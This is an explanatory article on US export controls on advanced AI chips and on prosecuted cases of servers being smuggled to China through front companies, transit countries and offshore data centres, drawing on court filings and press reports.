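# AI chip smuggling through intermediaries and the record of sanctions against it

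## Which chips are controlled and which states are shut out

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to buyers whom export law bars from having them. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and it also bars sales to Russia, Iran, North Korea and several smaller states. Chinese buyers in particular have still obtained chips through brokers, front companies (firms that buy in their own name to hide the real customer), transit countries and rented data centres abroad.

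Governments faced similar methods of evasion when they tried to keep nuclear equipment, weapons parts and money from North Korea, Russia and several countries seeking nuclear weapons. Some of those countries' weapons programmes still slowed or stopped, which is why the older record matters for chips. That record covers export controls, which forbid or license the sale of particular goods, and sanctions, which are wider restrictions on trade, finance or travel that states use to punish, coerce or weaken a target. There is no treaty on AI chips, and the controls in force are mainly American law, which uses its own units, lists and country groups.

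### Chips, servers and clusters

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, which takes many simple multiplications at once, as does training a large AI model. A single chip can do little of this work, so manufacturers typically mount eight in a server with fast memory, and a data centre links hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster that works on one model. Smugglers therefore deal largely in servers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one unnamed person quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

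Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, an American designer, dominates the GPU business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Customers are slow to abandon the software Nvidia has developed over years. AMD, also American, sells comparable processors, and Google and Amazon design their own, mostly for their own data centres. None of these firms manufactures its leading chips. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and it also makes nearly all the rival designs. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

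This concentration is the main reason to think that control might work at all. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress conceded that one country's controls on widely available items "generally are less effective". *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites that passage alongside the nearly one trillion chips sold each year. Most of those are cheap components with many makers, and they turn up in Russian missiles. AI processors are a small fraction of the total.

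### How the law measures a chip

American regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles). Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

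Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which kind of arithmetic a maker quotes. The H100 is about half as fast in 16-bit operations as in 8-bit ones, but each operation counts double, so the score barely changes. TPP can also be added across chips. A November 2026 rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. The newer H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

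Researchers use a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), to add up mixed batches of chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, bases the unit on 8-bit operations per second and counts 400 of the older A100 chips as 126 H100e. On that ratio, an A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, just above the main threshold of 4,800 in American rules. Epoch AI's conversions for batches that include the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, imply that each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. A count of smuggled chips can therefore differ by more than half from a count of their computing power.

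### Licences, country groups and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its basic tool is the licence, which permits a particular transaction. How restrictive a licence requirement is depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review".

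The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers chips that have never been in the United States, because BIS claims jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rule over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for advanced chips this rule still applies to destinations worldwide. So a Malaysian company that lawfully buys a server containing Taiwanese-made chips needs American permission before reselling it to China.

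Country Group D:5 is the list of states under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong, and BIS names Macau separately. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the restrictions also apply to companies located elsewhere if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid them by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore.

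The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. A listed firm can get around this by setting up a new company under another name, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months, after trade talks with Beijing, BIS suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

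The US can enforce these controls only against people its courts and regulators can reach. Epoch AI points out that selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise smuggled servers for resale, even though he may be breaking US law on transfers.

### The rules since 2022

BIS introduced its general controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Their stated purpose, which Gerut quotes, was to cut China off from computing power that could serve "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance. The first version covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China variants with slower links.

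In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This caught the slowed-down variants. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the same package extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop goods passing through third states, and added 13 firms to the Entity List. BIS also barred shipments to third countries if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how lawyers have argued since then about what that clause means.

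Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of memory. China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, when BIS imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025. The US lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip was then roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle, and far more capable than the H20. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, required licences for large-scale renting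 of chips to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, and extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Where H200 sales stand

BIS put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026 by moving the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, screening by the Chinese customers and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. A 25 percent tariff also applied to chips entering the United States on their way to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter.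 According to the summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, and neither it nor the companies immediately commented.

Washington issued licences quickly, but deliveries lagged. By May it had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The buyers had drawn back after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun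 shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, though *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

In November, Chairman Brian Mast released the licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had applied to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Those totals include AMD's equivalent chips. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that large approved orders were still marked "not shipped", so the approvals don't show how many chips were delivered.

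Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 a chip, but an H200 sells for several times as much. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sales to China, or the count is too high.

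On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive days before, returned to the post after 11 days and on 1 December defended sales to China before Congress, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor the press had reported a restart by 3 December. At that date, American policy allowed licensed H200 sales, but Beijing was blocking large-scale imports and Nvidia had stopped supplying. Blackwell chips and the even newer Rubin chips remained barred, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* noted.

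### What "non-treaty state" means

In nuclear affairs, a non-treaty state is one outside the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. But membership was a poor guide to conduct. Iraq and Libya secretly pursued nuclear weapons as members, in breach of the treaty, as did North Korea before it left, so suppliers who watched only non-members would have missed these cases.

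No treaty governs AI chips, so the states shut out are those that the US-led controls exclude, and China is by far the most important. This group differs from the states outside the 1968 nuclear treaty. China and Russia belong to that treaty as recognised nuclear powers, while India is outside it and does not appear in Country Group D:5. A member that breaks the nuclear treaty breaks its own promise, but China never consented to the chip rules. Its embassy in Washington told Gerut that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls.

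In proposals for an international agreement on AI, the phrase has a third meaning. It refers to states that would decline to join and might then lose access to chips. Nobody yet knows which states those would be.

### Denial, delay and changes of policy

People who say that a control regime "failed" often don't specify what it failed to do. One possible aim is denial, which means keeping the goods out of a state's hands. Every smuggled server counts against a regime on that test, but the number smuggled matters more than whether any get through. The tripling in the price of H200 servers suggests that supply is well short of demand in China. However, the price figure comes from one unnamed source, and Beijing's own import limits must account for part of the increase.

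Delay is a more modest aim, in which the target still gets some of the goods, or learns to make them, but later, at greater cost or on a smaller scale. Much of the American argument about chips is about delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry in any case and that selling it American chips gives it "a big boost" in the meantime. Huang argues that a ban drives Chinese firms to develop rival chips sooner, while sales keep them dependent on American technology. Both men have commercial interests, Huang in the sales and Amodei in the AI race that the chips would feed. Beijing's conduct in 2026 counts somewhat against Huang's argument, because it held back imports of a better chip than its own industry could make precisely to avoid dependence. But this does not show that China would have pushed as hard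 without the earlier bans, which one would need to know to judge whether they caused delay.

The most ambitious aim of sanctions is to change a government's policy. The UN imposed sanctions on North Korea and demanded that it abandon its nuclear weapons. Such sanctions can block many shipments and still fail. The chip controls come with no comparable demand on China. Washington has used them in bargaining instead. It suspended the ownership rule as a result of trade negotiations, and Trump presented the decision to allow H200 sales to China as an agreement with President Xi Jinping.

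## How servers pass from a lawful seller to a barred buyer

In most known smuggling schemes, a manufacturer or dealer sells AI servers to a customer who can lawfully own them, and someone then moves the servers on to China. The price, the quantity and even the first delivery address in the paperwork can be true. The false statement is usually about who will use the servers, and the people who make it may later have to fake leases, labels and inspections to support it.

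The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with the company, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. The claims below about Liaw and Chang are allegations.

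### One server's route

The chain starts with a customer in China that knows the purpose of the arrangement but appears nowhere in the manufacturer's records. The Justice Department named no Chinese customer when it announced the charges. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the servers went to Alibaba through a company in Thailand. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware.

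Brokers connect barred buyers with people who can obtain servers, so they know who is supplying the servers and who is buying them. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang also knew this, and that they and the brokers used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

The orders came from a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. They allege that Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use, and that it bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The orders and the servers were real, but the executives and the defendants allegedly worked together to prepare false records that presented Company-1 as the end user.

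Super Micro had a compliance team to check such records, but it had to judge the sales from papers that its own colleagues had allegedly helped to fake. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly knew where the servers were going and took steps to get the holds lifted.

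Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. Until then, nobody needed to lie about where the servers were. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without an American licence. A shipper can do this knowing little more than the next address. Nearly all the cases below involve a similar stop in a transit country, as did the shipment of servers to Russia through India.

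Money travels in the opposite direction from the servers. Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, which would have seen a Southeast Asian company paying an American manufacturer for servers it had in fact ordered. Payments from Chinese customers to Company-1 would reveal more, but a manufacturer does not normally see its customer's bank statements.

Company-1 ordered $2.5 billion of servers in all, a figure that press reports often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China in the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. They gave no total for the servers sent to China over the two years when they announced the charges, but if they are right, it must be at least $510 million and could approach $2.5 billion.

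### The staged inspections

AI servers need a great deal of power and cooling, so a compliance team can check whether a company that has bought thousands of them has a data centre to put them in. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. He also allegedly worked with its executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

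In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't include the exact count, but it puts the number of dummies in the thousands.

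Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers should have raised questions. If those servers accounted for the whole $2.5 billion, they cost nearly $1.2 million each. Servers with H100 chips cost about $280,000 each in the Earthmade case, described below. The newer B200 servers are more expensive, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Either the audit covered only part of what Company-1 had bought, or Company-1 made many of its purchases later.

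The US Commerce Department then arranged its own end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are with the declared user. On 18 December 2025, the day before the check, surveillance cameras at a warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun allegedly answered questions during the inspection, posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

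An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can confirm that the labels are in the warehouse, but not that working servers are. In this case, someone had allegedly separated the labels from the servers on purpose. The camera footage makes the December episode one of the better-documented parts of the prosecution. Sun's guilty plea also supports it, since the offences he admitted include conspiring to defraud the United States, but his plea does not bind Liaw or Chang.

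### What Super Micro knew, and where the case stands

Super Micro maintains that it was a victim. On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Charles Liang, its chief executive, later wrote that the individuals had deceived the company. It cut ties with all three men, and Liaw left the board. In August, after an independent review, the company said that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had been part of senior management until a few months earlier.

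Nvidia told AP that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". Rybicki, an outside commentator, told Fortune (2026) that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That may be unfair to the compliance staff. If the indictment is accurate, they stopped shipments and went to look, and then colleagues, including a board member, misled them.

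Some Super Micro shareholders reject the company's account and have sued it, claiming that a former chief growth officer must have known of illicit sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew*. The company replied that she did not manage its relationship with Nvidia or decide which customers received Nvidia's chips, and that she left voluntarily. No court has ruled on the claim.

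Investigations also continue in Singapore and the United States. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 of Super Micro's limited cooperation with an inquiry into possible false declarations over server purchases. The company said it had been responsive. Manhattan prosecutors are examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, formerly of the chip buyer Megaspeed, helped to smuggle Super Micro's products, according to one unnamed source in The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

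Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. He admitted three counts of conspiracy (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States) and one of obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The original indictment did not include the obstruction count. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the hearing, which may be when it became public. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for them. He is under home detention in New York, the authorities have frozen two of his bank accounts, and the judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

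His testimony could matter a good deal for Liaw, who is free on a $5 million bond. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that it was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help Liaw's defence. EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, has not appeared in the case.

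### American companies as the front

Hao Global, a small company near Houston, had no help from inside a manufacturer, as far as the public record shows. Alan Hao Hsu founded it in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he began ordering H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a vacant office suite and a fake address. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

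Smugglers benefit from buying through an American company because a sale within the United States is not an export, so the supplier needs no licence and has no foreign customer to investigate. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the country unless the government licensed their export. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, and he then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. The scheme used records that were false about both the goods and the identity of the recipient.

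Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They paid the supplier about $53 million, so Chinese customers had financed nearly all the purchases. When customers provide the money, a broker with almost no assets can order chips worth many times what it owns.

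Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, in an investigation prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million of chips reached China, and Ganjei said the authorities had kept roughly another $100 million from leaving. Commerce Department agents had stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

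Prosecutors charged two other men they connect to the same Hong Kong logistics company. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly worked with people who obtained chips through straw purchasers, buyers who conceal that they are acting for someone else. His workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the mislabelled goods and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. In December 2025, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

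Prosecutors in Tampa charged four people in November 2025, alleging that 400 A100 chips had reached China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. Agents disrupted two more shipments, which would have included newer chips.

ALX Solutions, a small exporter near Los Angeles, was founded shortly after the first controls of October 2022. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran it, alleging that the company made about 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* covers a separate case, in which three people were charged with allegedly seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to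 China through Thailand.

Earthmade Computer is harder to recognise as a front because its business was selling computers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. He allegedly used the company, based near Los Angeles, to buy servers in 2023 and 2024 and send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui could not be reached for comment and that the available court documents listed no lawyer for him.

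Much of the paperwork can be accurate, as one Earthmade order shows. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Exporters did not then need a licence to send such servers to Malaysia. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list may well have been accurate, since the servers went to Kuala Lumpur first. The false documents were those that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

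Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies don't usually pay for the goods they move, so these payments suggest that someone else was the buyer.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving about $390 million of servers. The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore's government traced the servers to Malaysia and said at the time that it did not know whether they had gone further. A fraud charge suits such a case because prosecutors have to prove that the buyer deceived the seller, but not that the servers ended up in China.

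Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, have taken a similar approach in a case over 130 servers with B300 chips, a later Blackwell model than the B200. Super Micro sold the servers to a Taiwanese company, Feihu Technology, for delivery in three stages, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. In August 2026, they brought charges of breach of trust and forgery. UDN reports eight defendants, while EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware report nine.

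The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, whom prosecutors call the central figure, and an employee of Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary. In September 2025 both suppliers sent people to inspect the data centre where Feihu was supposed to keep the servers. Feihu had allegedly passed off a price quotation from the data-centre operator as a lease, and the space could not have held 130 such servers. Prosecutors allege the Nvidia manager knew this, hid it from Nvidia's reviewers and urged the company to speed up the deal before the reviewers had finished. He also allegedly concealed that Feihu was short of money and that the payments came from companies in mainland China.

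Feihu may not have planned every sale to China from the start. When it took delivery of the first two servers, its original buyer could not pay, and a manager at another firm introduced it to two customers on the mainland. The scheme failed with the last 56 servers, which were to leave through Japan. Taiwanese customs demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods, and one of the men involved allegedly submitted false information to obtain it. At a hearing in November, a project manager from the data-centre operator denied any crime. He compared his company's role to a landlord's and said customers in the industry commonly move their servers.

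### The cases compared

The scale figures in this table come from prosecutors. Some refer to orders, some to goods that reached China and some to attempts.

| Case | Scale | Route to China | Type of intermediary | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, Manhattan | About $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Foreign front company, allegedly working with company insiders | Sun guilty by plea; Liaw pleads not guilty; Chang a fugitive |
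| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempts; about $50 million reached China | US, Singapore and Malaysia, Hong Kong | Dormant American company | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, related to Hao Global | Over $30 million seized | From US warehouses | Straw purchasers and relabelling | Charges pending in December 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips, plus attempts | US, Malaysia and Thailand | Supposed property company | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
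| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | About 20 shipments | US, Singapore and Malaysia | Small American exporter | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Over $300 million | US, Malaysia and Singapore | American computer dealer | Charges against the owner, September 2026 |
| Singapore | About $390 million of servers | Singapore, Malaysia; final destination unproven | Singapore companies | Fraud charges against three men, February 2025 |
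| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Taiwan; Japan for the last batch | Taiwanese company, allegedly with supplier staff | Indictment, August 2026; one defendant denies guilt in court |

Much of the table is still untested in court. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas and judgments among five American cases, and a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of them, but it does not identify that case or the evidence. The ruling is still a reason for caution about charges that rest on seized messages or equipment, because a court may exclude such evidence even when it looks damning in an indictment.

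Malaysia and Singapore are common transit countries because American exporters could send advanced chips there without a licence until November 2026. A smuggler who invented a user in Kuala Lumpur therefore had to convince only the seller. Payment is the other common weakness. In the Hao Global, ALX, Earthmade and Keelung cases, the money allegedly came from someone other than the declared user of the goods. Comparing the bank records with the shipping papers could have revealed this, but the bank held the first and the seller or shipper held the second, and investigators generally brought them together only after the servers had left.

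### What an insider adds

A small reseller has to pass the seller's checks as an outsider. Hao Global's first sale was worth $10.8 million, although it had an empty office and no recent business, both of which even a brief background check would probably have revealed. Resellers are cheap to set up, since the Chinese customer supplies the money, and a new one can easily take over when the authorities catch the old one. Earthmade's case suggests that resellers can also grow large if they have a real business as cover.

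Insiders can divert servers on a much larger scale. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 is more than three times everything Hao Global bought or tried to buy in eight months. An insider can direct scarce servers to a favoured customer, explain away anything odd about that customer, and may outrank the compliance staff who object. The seller's own checks are then much less useful, because the person vouching for the customer is part of the scheme.

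Schemes like the alleged Super Micro diversion need many people and leave a lot of evidence. That one allegedly involved Company-1's executives, several brokers and a logistics company, and it produced encrypted messages, false leases, thousands of replicas and hours of work in front of a security camera. A man who did some of that work may now testify against the others. Hao Global's paperwork was much simpler.

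The Keelung case falls between these types. Feihu was a minor company that allegedly could not afford the servers it ordered, but help from a few employees at its suppliers was enough to get the order through. The deal was small by Super Micro's standards, so insiders evidently take part in smaller schemes as well as billion-dollar ones. But prosecutors see only detected schemes, so we can't tell from the cases so far how common insiders are.

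The licence rule of November 2026 makes part of this trade harder, because a front company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand must now deceive BIS as well as the seller, unless it belongs to a group headquartered in the United States. The rule does much less to stop a company like Hao Global, which bought its chips in the United States and lied only when it shipped them.

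## Offshore data centres: rented computing and missing chips

A Chinese company can train an AI model on American chips without owning them or bringing them to China. It can rent servers in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its training data and software there over a network. The servers train the model, often for weeks, and the company then downloads it. This is called remote access, and cloud-computing companies sell it to ordinary customers worldwide.

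Until November 2026 American law did not restrict most of this renting, because export controls apply when someone ships or transfers a chip, and renting involves neither. BIS concentrated on who bought the chips. In a rule published that January (Federal Register, 2026), it kept a presumption of denial for sales to companies headquartered in China or Macau, even if they wanted the chips elsewhere. BIS would therefore almost certainly have refused to let a Chinese company buy servers for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent identical servers from a Malaysian owner without needing permission. In June BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with its rules did not have to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

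BIS now argues that the law was always stricter than this. Since 2023, chips "for an entity" headquartered in China have needed a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's view that this wording covers any data centre where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". Even if BIS is right, a Chinese customer could generally rent just under half of a data centre, or thousands of chips at a large site.

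### Renting, intermediaries and removal

In the simplest arrangement, the Chinese customer signs the rental contract in its own name. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, which a Chinese technology giant is expected to use.

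A Chinese customer may also work through a firm that is foreign-owned on paper. The firm buys the chips in its own name, but the customer finances it, directs it or takes nearly all its capacity. An end-use check is little help, because an inspector will find every server in place and running. Investigators need loan agreements, customer contracts and the names of the people who actually run the business.

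Physically removing the chips is a different offence, in which someone has them delivered to an offshore data centre and later ships them to China. American law prohibited this throughout. An honest count of the servers would expose the removal. The smuggler uses the data centre mainly to explain the original purchase.

Critics of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, suspect it of both serving as an intermediary and removing chips. Evidence for one suspicion does not support the other. A loan from a Chinese technology group suggests that the group wanted computing power abroad, while missing servers suggest that somebody wanted the hardware itself. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor had announced charges against it by early December 2026.

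### Who controlled Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands, according to ETV Bharat's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left In 2025 As Company Conducts Internal Probe* (2026), an AP report. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became a director that month. By November she was no longer a listed director, and the shares had passed to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman.

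The second transfer came within weeks of the October 2023 rules, though that may be a coincidence. After it, a supplier who checked the register for an owner would find a Singaporean. When Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, went to the address of Tan's company Monster Investment, they found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. They could not find out where Tan was. Megaspeed has since issued a statement in his name, saying that it takes American export law "extremely seriously".

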